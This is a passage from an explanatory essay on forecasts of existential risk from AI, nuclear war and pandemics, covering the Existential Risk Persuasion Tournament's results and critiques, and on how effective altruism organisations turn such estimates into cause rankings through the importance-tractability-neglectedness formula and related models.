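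Participants argued for four months, but very few changed their minds. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, blamed the format, which spread everyone's attention over 59 questions. He noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the participants he dealt with, and found that many superforecasters saw recent AI progress as another round of hype. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on distant questions, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. They point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. This fits their explanation, but it would also happen if AI were fairly safe now and very dangerous later.

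The choice of participants probably also contributed to the gap. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The institute had also recruited some of the experts because they already studied existential risk, and people who think a danger is negligible rarely make a career of studying it.

### Disagreement about levels and about order

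The gap between the groups varies widely by risk. For AI, the experts' median is nearly six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and eight times for extinction. For nuclear catastrophe, the experts' median is only double. For catastrophic natural pandemics, where both groups could start from centuries of records, the superforecasters gave the slightly higher figure. The gap is widest for extinction from an engineered pathogen, where the estimates differ by a factor of 100.

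Dividing a group's extinction estimate by its catastrophe estimate gives only a rough idea of how likely the group thought a catastrophe was to lead to extinction, because these figures are medians. For AI, the result is 25% for experts and 18% for superforecasters, so they disagree mostly about whether a catastrophe will happen. For engineered pathogens it is 33% and about 1%, so they disagree mainly about how bad a catastrophe would be. For nuclear weapons it is 7% and 2%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* traces much of that difference to nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. Some participants thought even a war between India and Pakistan could cause one, while others doubted that a global war would.

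A funder who only wants to know which risk ranks first doesn't need the two groups to agree on probabilities. If every superforecaster estimate were exactly a fifth of the expert estimate, the rankings would be the same. Both groups rank AI first and natural pathogens last as causes of extinction, but they disagree about which risk is most likely to cause a catastrophe. The experts consider AI more likely than nuclear weapons to do so, while the superforecasters consider nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI.

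The expert ranking calls for some caution because it compares AI specialists' views of AI with nuclear specialists' views of nuclear war, and specialists might overrate the risk they study. There is a hint of this in the nuclear figures. Nuclear experts and experts from other fields both put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 8%, but the nuclear experts thought extinction about three times as likely, at 0.55% against 0.19%. Williams also reports that every group considered biological risk the least likely of the three human-made risks to cause extinction, which doesn't fit the experts' 1% for engineered pathogens. That 1% comes from seven respondents, too few to settle which risk ranks second.

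More encouragingly for ranking, participants who gave high estimates for one risk tended to give high estimates for the others too. Part of the disagreement about levels may therefore come from general optimism or pessimism, which raises or lowers all of a person's estimates together and affects their order much less.

The order also changes with the planning horizon, as it did in the invented example of a technology that nobody will have for twenty years:

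| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, experts: AI / nuclear | 0.35% / 1% | 5% / 3.4% | 12% / 8% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters: AI / nuclear | 0.01% / 0.5% | 0.73% / 1.83% | 2.13% / 4% |
| Extinction, experts: AI / nuclear | 0.02% / 0.02% | 1.1% / 0.12% | 3% / 0.55% |
| Extinction, superforecasters: AI / nuclear | 0.0001% / 0.001% | 0.03% / 0.01% | 0.38% / 0.074% |

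AI does not lead in any row for the period to 2030, but it leads in all but one by 2050. A government planning for the next eight years and a foundation planning for the century could therefore have accepted the same forecasts and ranked the two risks differently.

The organisers also asked participants to set priorities by dividing an extra $10,000 among the risks, then the time of 100 new researchers, and then $50 billion in an imagined world where nobody had yet spent anything on prevention. According to Hadshar, who analysed the AI results with the institute, both groups gave AI the largest share every time, except that in the survey after the tournament the superforecasters gave nuclear risk the most of the $50 billion and put AI second. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded at present, even though they thought it should get less than nuclear risk overall.

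The superforecasters may have simply followed their own estimates of the level of risk both times, rather than treating level and priority separately. The $10,000 question concerned "X-risk avoidance", and they ranked AI first for extinction. The $50 billion question concerned catastrophic risk, for which they ranked nuclear weapons first.

These forecasts are also hard to translate into priorities. Williams notes that participants gave all-things-considered probabilities, which already include whatever they expect governments to do. One person might give AI a low figure because the danger seems slight, and another because strict regulation seems likely. Only the first person has a reason to spend less on reducing the risk. Forecasts conditional on particular policies would distinguish these two views, and Williams recommends asking for them in future.

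### The first results

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, a count that seems to treat each date as a separate question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports that both groups badly underestimated progress in AI. Four of the questions concerned scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened were:

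| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts were less wrong each time. If the four events were unrelated, we could multiply the ratios of the two columns, and the results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four went the same way, largely because language models improved faster than people expected. It is safer to treat them as closer to a single event, which would favour the experts by between two and four to one.

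Both groups made the opposite error on climate technology, overestimating its progress, and the experts were further off than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median had been 0.32 million and the experts' 0.60 million.

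Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Individual participants failed to beat either a rule that predicts no change or one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

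Both rules did well partly because many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen. Neither rule helps with forecasting extinction. A no-change rule would forecast survival every year and would be right until the year extinction happened.

Participants' accuracy on these 38 questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about risk in 2100. The most accurate quarter were not consistently more or less worried than the rest. So we can't use the track record so far to choose between the 3% and 0.38% estimates for extinction from AI.

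The superforecasters' large underestimates of AI may be a reason for them to raise their estimates of AI risk, and a survey after the tournament gives some idea of how much. They put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, but at 1% if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070, meaning cheap systems that can fully replace human labour or something equally transformative. The experts who answered went from 2% to 6% on the same assumption. Agreeing that AGI will arrive by 2070 would therefore raise both groups' estimates but still leave them far apart. The gap is narrower for extinction by 2200, which superforecasters put at 3% and experts at 7%, so the two groups may disagree about this century partly because they disagree about how fast the risk will develop.

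The main tournament closed in October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and forecasters elsewhere became more worried soon afterwards. Scott Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) reports that over the following year, the forecast on the site Metaculus's question about an AI catastrophe rose from 6% to 15%. But when the institute returned to a few tournament participants in May 2023, they mostly stood by their answers. In 2025 it announced a standing panel of experts to forecast AI progress repeatedly. Tracking the same people over time should make it easier to separate changes of opinion from changes in who replied.

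### Forecasts beyond ten years

Superforecasters earned the name on questions that resolved within about two years. Very few people have recorded probabilities and then waited decades to check them. Philip Tetlock, one of the tournament's organisers, collected forecasts in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. His team's results, published in 2023, showed that specialists beat generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on borders, where accuracy also fell faster with time. This is some reason to listen to nuclear experts about the 2040s, but much less reason to trust anyone on AI, because the nuclear forecasters could reason from countries that had already acquired the weapons.

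Reciprocal scores, which are meant to fill this gap, favour the lower estimates. Among the fifth of superforecasters who best predicted other people's answers, the median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%, about a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters. Among the top fifth of AI experts it was 0.24%, against 3% for all AI experts, though that top fifth was only five people. If people who are better at predicting other forecasters are also better at predicting the world, these lower numbers deserve more weight. Hadshar gives a good reason to doubt this: the superforecasters scored better than the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with one another. The two groups were equally good at predicting the experts' answers.

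### How wording changes the answers

The organisers also surveyed college graduates, whose answers depended heavily on the format of the question. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* points out that the graduates' estimates of the chance of extinction were about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as 1 in 10,000, than when they answered in percentages. A change of that size would turn 2% into 1 in 50 million. The odds version apparently included examples of very unlikely events, which may have lowered the estimates as much as the odds format did.

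An institute employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that it probably affected the tournament much less, since most of the experts had already thought through their views and superforecasters are used to small probabilities. This is plausible, but nobody had tested it. Even a tenfold effect would be larger than the gap between the two groups on extinction from AI.

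Some of the tournament's other questions allow a partial check. Participants also gave the year by which they thought there was a 5% chance of extinction. Williams reports medians of 2080 for experts and 2250 for superforecasters, which fit reasonably well with their estimates of a 6% and 1% chance by 2100. The graduates were much less consistent. Their median year for extinction was 2500, but they expected only 9 billion more people to be born, which would take about 70 years at the present rate of roughly 130 million births a year.

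Answers from separate groups of superforecasters are less consistent. In the tournament, their median was 1.83% for a nuclear catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2050. In a later survey, 41 superforecasters gave a median of 1% for nuclear incidents that kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The second event requires far fewer deaths, so it should be more likely, even with five fewer years. Differences between the panels may explain part of this discrepancy, but superforecaster medians for nuclear risk are evidently accurate to within a factor of a few at best.

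AI researchers' forecasts also depend on how a question is worded. In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at the main AI conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart.

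The survey's questions about extinction show a smaller effect of the same kind. The median researcher put a 5% probability on AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Other respondents, asked about the same outcome resulting specifically from an inability to control advanced AI, gave a median of 10%. Losing control is only one way for AI to cause that outcome, so the second probability can't actually be higher than the first. Naming a mechanism probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

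### Whether governments should use the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should disregard such figures for AI. They start from the premise that a state that restricts people's freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models, owes them a justification that goes beyond a controversial belief. In their view, a probability can be part of that justification only if the forecaster can explain where it came from.

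They then argue that none of the available ways to justify a probability works for extinction from AI. Insurers rely on records of similar cases, but nothing similar to extinction from AI has happened. People have tried comparing it to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but we can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. Astronomers can justify a probability for a large asteroid impact because they have counted thousands of small ones and understand the physics that connects the two, but there is no comparable theory of technological progress and government.

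The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, which varies widely. A quarter of the tournament's AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The upper quartile among superforecasters was 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found speculation that anyone might offer, such as a scenario in which an AI system cools the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally kills everyone.

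A good record on other questions is weak evidence that a forecaster estimates very small risks accurately. This is the essay's most original argument. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another also knows it but never says less than 1%. The second overstates every very small risk, perhaps ten-thousandfold. If each answers a separate mixture of ordinary questions, it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts before the first could be relied on to have the better score under the logarithmic rule, and about a trillion under the Brier rule, another common way of scoring forecasts. Small exaggerations of rare risks barely worsen a score, and luck on the other questions affects it far more. But under the logarithmic rule, giving zero probability to something that then happens brings an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to aim high.

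The numbers are so large because rare events make up a small part of the mixture. A test using only rare events would expose the fault much sooner. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events that really have a one-in-a-million chance. If the forecasts were right, about three of the events should happen, and the chance that none does would be 0.99^300, or 5%. So a test could in principle measure whether people exaggerate small risks, and someone should run one. Its results might still not apply to extinction from AI, because the 300 events would be of other kinds, which brings back the problem of finding similar cases.

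Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the estimates to be too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who fear extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They set aside reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think the people who want restrictions have to prove their case. That is a defensible rule about who must justify coercion, but a one-sided way to estimate the risk. The rule also doesn't apply when a government divides a research budget between AI and pandemics, since that involves no coercion.

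In a reply, a Metaculus employee concedes that estimates of AI risk depend heavily on people's worldviews but defends stating them. Words like "negligible" express probabilities too, but vaguely, and readers interpret them very differently. Repeatedly revising a number also makes unusual events easier to follow. The Metaculus forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% on 15 December 2021 to 45% by 28 January, then jumped to 70% on 11 February, while newspapers were still publishing articles that confidently predicted either outcome. The invasion began on 24 February. This is a fair example of what forecasts can do, but a war between neighbours with troops at the border is much closer to past experience than extinction from AI.

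The reply is more persuasive on conditional forecasts, because readers can see contradictions in stated numbers that they would miss in words. Its example is a sceptic who puts extinction from AI at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. After such an attack, the sceptic would raise the extinction estimate to one in 1,000. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of the attack times a one in 1,000 chance of extinction after it is already one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. Either the sceptic's real estimate was above one in a million to begin with, or the attack should raise it to one in 10,000 at most.

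The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object in principle to putting probabilities on unique events, and they favour forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, for which a track record would be informative. For extinction, they want policies that are "compatible with a range of possible estimates of AI risk" and do some good even if the risk is negligible. One question raised in the reply is which range they mean. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that restricting AI development would increase the risk of extinction. That prediction is itself a judgement about probabilities that no past case or accepted theory supports.

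## Turning estimates into priorities: cause ranking in effective altruism

A funder with a fixed budget has to decide where the next dollar goes, however rough the probabilities are. Cause ranking is meant to settle this by comparing whole problems on importance, tractability and neglectedness. According to EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky first developed the method around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became the foundation Open Philanthropy. Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out a quantitative version in late 2014, and the careers charity 80,000 Hours then adopted it.

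### The formula and its units

The funder wants to know the good done per extra dollar. Cotton-Barratt's version splits this into three ratios:

good done / extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar).

The ratios are, in order, importance, tractability and neglectedness. "% of problem solved" is the denominator of importance and the numerator of tractability, so it cancels when the ratios are multiplied. "% increase in resources" cancels in the same way, leaving good done per extra dollar.

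Suppose that solving a problem completely would save a million lives, so each 1% solved saves 10,000. Suppose also that a 1% increase in resources would solve 0.2% of the problem. If the world now spends $100 million a year on it, an extra $1 million is a 1% increase and would save 10,000 × 0.2 × 1 = 2,000 lives, at $500 each.

The equation is true by definition, so it helps only if the three factors are easier to estimate than their product. Neglectedness is often easier to estimate because it depends only on current spending, which someone may have counted.

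### What diminishing returns add

Let *R* be current spending on a problem, *p*(*R*) the fraction of the problem that this spending solves, and *I* the good done by solving all of it. The next dollar does *I* × *p*′(*R*) of good, where *p*′(*R*) is the slope of the curve at the current level of spending. Multiplying and dividing by *R* gives the three factors again:

*I* × [*R* × *p*′(*R*)] × [1/*R*].

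The middle term, tractability, is a constant *k* at any level of spending if returns diminish logarithmically, meaning that every doubling of resources solves the same share of the problem. The slope is then *k*/*R*, and the next dollar does *Ik*/*R* of good. Other things being equal, a dollar therefore does a tenth as much good on a problem that already receives ten times the money. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defends logarithmic returns as the most likely pattern, because people take the best opportunities first.

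When returns are constant, neglectedness doesn't affect how much good another dollar does. If each dollar solves a fixed fraction *c* of the problem, tractability is *cR*, which grows with spending and exactly offsets the neglectedness term, 1/*R*. The next dollar does *Ic* of good, however much has already been spent. *Against neglectedness* objects that the definitions lead people to give neglectedness too much weight, as they would in this case. The formula also breaks down for a problem that nobody has worked on, because any spending is then an infinite percentage increase.

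The factors are not independent, since a problem may be neglected because it is hard to solve. The framework's example is ageing. It accounts for almost two thirds of global ill health, but very few institutes work on its causes, partly because many scientists think such work would fail.

The product is still correct if the estimates of all three factors assume the present level of spending. But people who score each factor separately by intuition may forget that one affects another. Will MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder have since replaced neglectedness with "leverage", which measures how existing work on a problem affects the value of additional work. Their version also covers problems with constant or increasing returns.

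### AI against engineered pandemics

Suppose that the world spends $600 million a year on reducing AI risk and $100 million on engineered pandemics, and that returns to both are logarithmic. These figures are invented. The next dollar should go to AI only if

(importance × tractability of AI) / 600 > (importance × tractability of pandemics) / 100,

which means that AI's importance times tractability must be more than six times as large. If we also suppose that the two catastrophes would be equally bad, the ratio of their probabilities can stand in for the ratio of their importance. The published estimates then give:

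| Estimate | AI | Engineered pathogen | Ratio | AI ranks first if its tractability is more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament experts, extinction by 2100 | 3% | 1% | 3 | 2 times as high |
| Tournament superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.01% | 38 | 0.16 times as high |
| Tournament experts, catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 3% | 4 | 1.5 times as high |
| Tournament superforecasters, catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 0.8% | 2.7 | 2.3 times as high |
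| Ord, existential catastrophe in 100 years | 10% | 3.3% | 3 | 2 times as high |

If AI and pathogens are equally tractable problems, AI ranks first only on the superforecasters' extinction estimates, even though the superforecasters were much less worried about AI than the experts were. This is because the gap between the two groups was far wider for pathogens, and the ranking depends only on the ratio of AI risk to pathogen risk.

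Taking the AI and pandemic estimates from different sources widens the range. Dividing the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI by the 2008 Oxford survey's 2% for pandemics gives a ratio of about 0.2. Dividing the experts' 3% for AI by 0.014%, the highest pandemic figure that Millett and Snyder-Beattie derived from data, gives a ratio of over 200. The choice of probabilities can therefore change the comparison by a factor of about 1,000, while the difference in funding changes it by a factor of six.

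Real spending is also uncertain. 80,000 Hours reports that preventing engineered pandemics gets $1–2 billion a year, and that fewer than 10,000 people work on reducing the risks from AI. Its *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* counts only about 1,000 people on AI alignment and control, and puts total spending on preventing the worst pandemics at "probably under $10 billion". The framework's scoring table equates 1,000 full-time staff with $100 million a year and 10,000 with $1 billion. At that rate, which is probably low for AI researchers, AI gets no more money than pandemics and perhaps much less, the reverse of the invented case. AI could then rank first even if its importance times tractability were lower than that of pandemics.

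### How 80,000 Hours scores and ranks problems

80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale on which two points represent a factor of ten. Since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, scorers add the three scores instead of multiplying the factors. A problem with 1,000 full-time staff scores 6 for neglectedness, and one with 10,000 scores 4. A problem scores 4 for solvability, 80,000 Hours' word for tractability, if doubling the effort would solve 1% of it.

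The organisation considers a total difference of four points, or a factor of 100, reasonable grounds for confidence, and a difference of three or less a close call. The sixfold difference in money in the invented case is worth only 1.6 points. If AI and pandemics were equally tractable, their scores would differ by at most 1.6 points in every row of the table above, so the comparison would always be a close call.

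The comparison between pandemics and climate change looks clearer. 80,000 Hours thinks a pandemic killing over 100 million people in the next century is about as likely as warming above 6°C. It adds that an engineered pandemic could kill over 90% of the population, whereas most of the Earth would still be habitable after 6°C of warming. Worldwide climate finance is about $1.6 trillion a year, at least 160 times the spending on the worst pandemics, which is a difference of 4.4 points in neglectedness. However, much of the $1.6 trillion is ordinary investment in things such as solar farms and electric vehicles, and the framework recommends scoring only the efforts of people deliberately working on the problem. Philanthropists alone spend $6–10 billion on climate change and $1 billion on preventing pandemics, a difference of no more than two points. Most of the gap in neglectedness therefore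 depends on what counts as climate spending.

80,000 Hours ranks power-seeking AI systems first, extreme power concentration second and engineered pandemics third, according to a copy of its list in Small Wars Journal (2026). Newer concerns follow, mostly about AI, such as the moral status of digital minds. Below these are war between great powers, factory farming, the suffering of wild animals, cheaply preventable disease in poor countries and climate change. The organisation shifted its research towards AI in 2025 and no longer actively investigates problems unrelated to AI, so the lower part of the list is likely to go out of date.

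The scores sometimes make one problem look 10,000 times as pressing as another, but the organisation doesn't believe the true differences are that large. It publicly claims that work on the top problems is 100 to 1,000 times as valuable as work on familiar causes such as education in rich countries. It is also "pretty sure" its ordering is wrong in some ways.

The ranking depends on a few large assumptions: that transformative AI may arrive soon, that future generations matter as much as people alive now, and that uncertain projects are worth funding for their expected value. Someone who rejected all of these would rank factory farming and global health much higher, and someone who also gave no weight to animals might put global health first. But someone who cared only about humans alive today and expected AI to match human abilities generally by 2030 might still rank AI and pandemics highest.

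### Coefficient Giving and splitting money between worldviews

Coefficient Giving's *Cause Selection*, written when the foundation was called Open Philanthropy, describes a search for causes that are strong on "some combination" of the three criteria. The search uses a series of investigations instead of a scoring formula. Staff begin with a shallow investigation, in which they talk to a few experts and find out how important the problem is, what anyone could do about it and who else is working on it. Promising causes get a longer investigation, with many more interviews, a review of the academic literature and sometimes small grants made mainly to learn what there is to fund.

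The foundation then decides whether there are enough grants above its standard of cost-effectiveness to justify hiring a specialist. It delays entering some fields if it can't find the right person, so a field's priority depends partly on who is available to work in it, which the formula leaves out. The foundation also commits to a cause for several years because it believes good grants require expertise and contacts. That makes it slower to respond when a risk changes, though it reviews its choices periodically.

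The foundation has not put all its money into the cause with the highest expected value. In 2016 Karnofsky argued for dividing it among worldviews, which are sets of moral and factual beliefs that favor different causes. One worldview might count only people alive today, another might give animals a lot of weight, and a third might give most weight to future generations.

Suppose a foundation considers two worldviews equally likely. On one, a dollar spent on AI safety does 100 units of good and a dollar spent on malaria nets does 1. On the other, the AI dollar does nothing and the nets still do 1. The average is 50 for AI and 1 for nets, so maximising expected value would give everything to AI. Even if the foundation had only 5% confidence in the first worldview, AI would average 5 and still get everything. Giving each worldview its own budget prevents the one with the largest estimates from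 determining all the spending. But if the numbers are right, the foundation knowingly does less good in expectation.

### Rethink Priorities' cross-cause model

In 2026 the research organisation Rethink Priorities launched a fund that uses an explicit model to divide donations between global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. Rethink Priorities argues that funders should compare interventions rather than causes, because people fund particular interventions, such as distributing nets or lobbying for safer laboratories, and interventions within one cause differ greatly in cost-effectiveness and risk. It estimates that 98% of effective altruism's effort on setting priorities in 2025 went into choosing between causes or within them, and 2% into comparing interventions across causes.

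Problem-level rankings depend on how people divide up the problems. Suppose that $10 million of the $600 million in the invented case goes to preventing small groups from seizing power with AI, and that this part has a tenth of the importance times tractability of AI risk as a whole. It gets a sixtieth of the money, so the next dollar there does six times as much good as the next dollar for AI risk as a whole. It would be misleading to compare that narrow problem with the whole of biological risk. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) added AI-enabled power grabs as a separate problem and merged nuclear weapons into great power conflict.

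For practical reasons, Rethink Priorities itself compares eight funds rather than individual interventions. The funds include one for AI safety, one for nuclear policy and one for preventing biological catastrophes. The model works as follows:

1. Researchers estimate how much good each fund does with its next dollar, and how quickly that declines as the fund grows.
2. They express the result for six periods, from the next five years to beyond 500 years, and for eight attitudes to risk.
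3. Each worldview converts the outcomes into years of human life, weights the six periods, chooses an attitude to risk and gives every fund a single score.
4. The model combines the worldviews' scores into one budget, by up to nine different methods.

One of these methods is Nash bargaining, which chooses the division that maximises the product of the worldviews' gains. Suppose that the two worldviews in the example above both gain nothing without an agreement. If AI safety gets a share *a* of the money, the worldviews' gains are 100*a* + (1 − *a*) and 1 − *a*. The product is largest when *a* is 49.5%. If the AI dollar were worth a billion under the first worldview instead of 100, AI safety's share would rise only to 50%.

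In Rethink Priorities' discussion of the launch, a staff member agreed with a reader that giving any substantial weight to effects beyond 500 years makes the scores of catastrophic-risk funds very large. The model limits this effect by using 14 worldviews, some of which give the distant future no weight. The organisation's earlier Moral Parliament tool uses the same general idea. Users give moral views seats in an imaginary parliament in proportion to their confidence in each, then see how different bargaining and voting rules would divide a budget. Such models can be used to see how a conclusion depends on moral assumptions, but not to decide which assumptions to make.

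The model partly addresses Cooke's objection that risks interact and that people should ask how much each adds to the overall risk. If a worldview includes a 10% probability of an AI catastrophe soon, the model lowers the score of every fund outside AI safety by 10%, since the catastrophe would cancel their benefits. But this discount doesn't include the benefit of AI safety work in preventing pandemics that AI would have made possible.

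The fund has paid out little so far. Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the first round distributed just over $700,000. Rethink Priorities has received grants from organisations behind at least five of the eight funds. It says it analyses every fund's cost-effectiveness independently, but it asks the funds for data where it can and uses fund managers' views to help estimate how quickly returns diminish.

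### The optimizer's curse

Anyone who ranks problems by uncertain estimates and picks the top one will tend to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. Suppose ten problems are all worth exactly 1, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 2.5, because it belongs to whichever problem was overestimated the most.

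A possible real-world example comes from 80,000 Hours. In the data on health treatments that inspired its founders, the best treatments appeared to be 15,000 times as cost-effective as the worst. Researchers later found mistakes that had inflated the top result, but the best treatments remained the best after correction.

The usual correction is to combine each estimate with a prior, which here means a view of how good such opportunities usually are. If both are normally distributed, the corrected value is

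prior mean + [*s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)] × (estimate − prior mean),

where *s* is the standard deviation of the prior and *e* that of the estimate's error. With a prior mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, an estimate of 10 with an error of 3 keeps only a tenth of its distance from the mean, and shrinks to 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.9. An estimate of 4 with an error of 1 keeps half of its distance, and shrinks to 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5. The smaller but more reliable estimate now ranks first.

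The result depends on the prior. If the standard deviation of the prior is 3 instead of 1, the estimates shrink to 5.5 and 3.7, and the order flips back. The two estimates are equal when the standard deviation is about 1.7. In global health, trials of hundreds of treatments show how widely cost-effectiveness varies. No similar evidence exists for preventing catastrophes that have never happened, so the prior is a judgement. Estimates for AI should probably shrink more than those for malaria nets, but nobody knows by how much. Refusing to believe very high scores, as 80,000 Hours does, is a rougher version of the same correction.

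*Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?* uses a prior in an extreme way. It starts with a model in which a nuclear weapon has a 1.31% chance of exploding in war each year, such a war has a 4.22% chance of leaving the world short of food, and a shortage has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. Multiplying these gives an extinction risk of about 5.5 in 10 billion a year. It then takes the geometric mean of this and a prior of 6.4 in 100 trillion, based on how many people past wars have killed. The result is about 6 in a trillion a year, over a million times lower than the superforecasters' estimate. On that estimate, a donor who wanted to prevent extinction would do far better to fund work on AI risk than on nuclear war.

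However, the one-in-a-million step is mostly judgement, and the correction for a flawed model applies here too. Even a 0.1% chance that the superforecasters are right would raise the figure more than a thousandfold. The essay grants that very low estimates deserve suspicion but argues that the history of war supports this one.

### Tiny probabilities of vast value

Some arguments for prioritizing existential risk depend on the number of people who might live in the future. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, quotes an example from Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill. If 10^14 people are still to come, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10^(−8), saves the equivalent of 10^14 × 10^(−8) = 1 million lives. On their main estimate of 10^24 future people, the same reduction saves the equivalent of 10^16 lives.

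These figures can justify almost any expense. 80,000 Hours, citing GiveWell, puts the cost of saving a life at about $3,000. At that rate, saving a million lives would justify $3 billion in donations. The larger figure would justify spending more than 200,000 years of the world's present economic output on a change in probability too small to detect. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for the willingness to accept whatever such calculations imply.

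One response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. But any threshold is arbitrary, and using one can lead groups to make bad decisions. If a thousand donors can each reduce a risk by one in 100 million, each might decide that their contribution is too small to count, although together they could reduce the risk by one in 100,000.

A more modest reply is that some work on catastrophic risks may be worth funding for the sake of people alive today. Suppose a programme removes a thousandth of the risk of extinction from AI. By the tournament experts' estimate of 3%, that would save an expected 240,000 of the 8 billion people now alive. Malaria nets would cost $720 million to save as many. By the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, the programme would save about 30,000 people, which would cost $91 million with nets. A $50 million programme would therefore save lives at a lower cost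 than nets on either estimate. The argument would still need evidence that $50 million could remove a thousandth of the risk, and tractability is the factor that people know least about.

### Not knowing whether the future will be good

The calculations with vast numbers also assume that future lives will be worth living on average. *Axiological Cluelessness* argues that we may be completely ignorant about this. Forecasts of politics, economies and technology become unreliable within a few decades at most, whereas the calculations cover at least 100 million years. If we have no reason to think a good long-term future is more likely than an equally bad one, the expected value of the long-term future is zero. Preventing extinction is then worth roughly as much as saving the people it would kill, and the paper concludes that some health charities would be a better use of money.

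That conclusion requires the good and bad possibilities to balance almost perfectly. Suppose that 10^14 future lives will be either as good as present lives or bad to the same degree. If the chance that they are good is 50.004% instead of 50%, their expected value equals that of all 8 billion people alive today. At 51%, it is 250 times as great. So the results of the paper's weaker version, which assumes we are only partly ignorant, depend on how many future people we expect. Some philosophers would reply that someone so ignorant shouldn't assign a probability as precise as 50.004%, or even 50%, and that the calculation therefore has no definite answer.

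Ignorance about the future can also change the order of catastrophic risks by removing the special importance of extinction. A person who cares only about present deaths should use the superforecasters' estimates for catastrophe, which make AI 2.7 times as likely a cause as an engineered pathogen, rather than their estimates for extinction, which make it 38 times as likely. In the invented case, where AI already receives six times as much money as pandemics, pandemics would then rank first on every row that is still relevant.

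### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who put existential risk first often rely on favourable assumptions without examining them. One is that humanity will last a very long time if it survives this century. If the risk of extinction is instead the same in every century, *r*, the expected number of further centuries is (1 − *r*)/*r*. Ord's overall figure of 1 in 6 gives five centuries, far fewer than the million that 80,000 Hours uses in a deliberately simplified illustration.

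If *r* is 1 in 6, removing all the risk from this century but none from later ones would raise the expected number of centuries from five to six. If *r* were 1%, it would raise the number from 99 to 100. The gain is one century in both cases, so a higher estimate of the risk doesn't make removing it more valuable, and it makes a cut of a fixed size less valuable. Reducing this century's risk by one percentage point adds one century if *r* is 1%, but only 0.06 of a century if *r* is 1 in 6.

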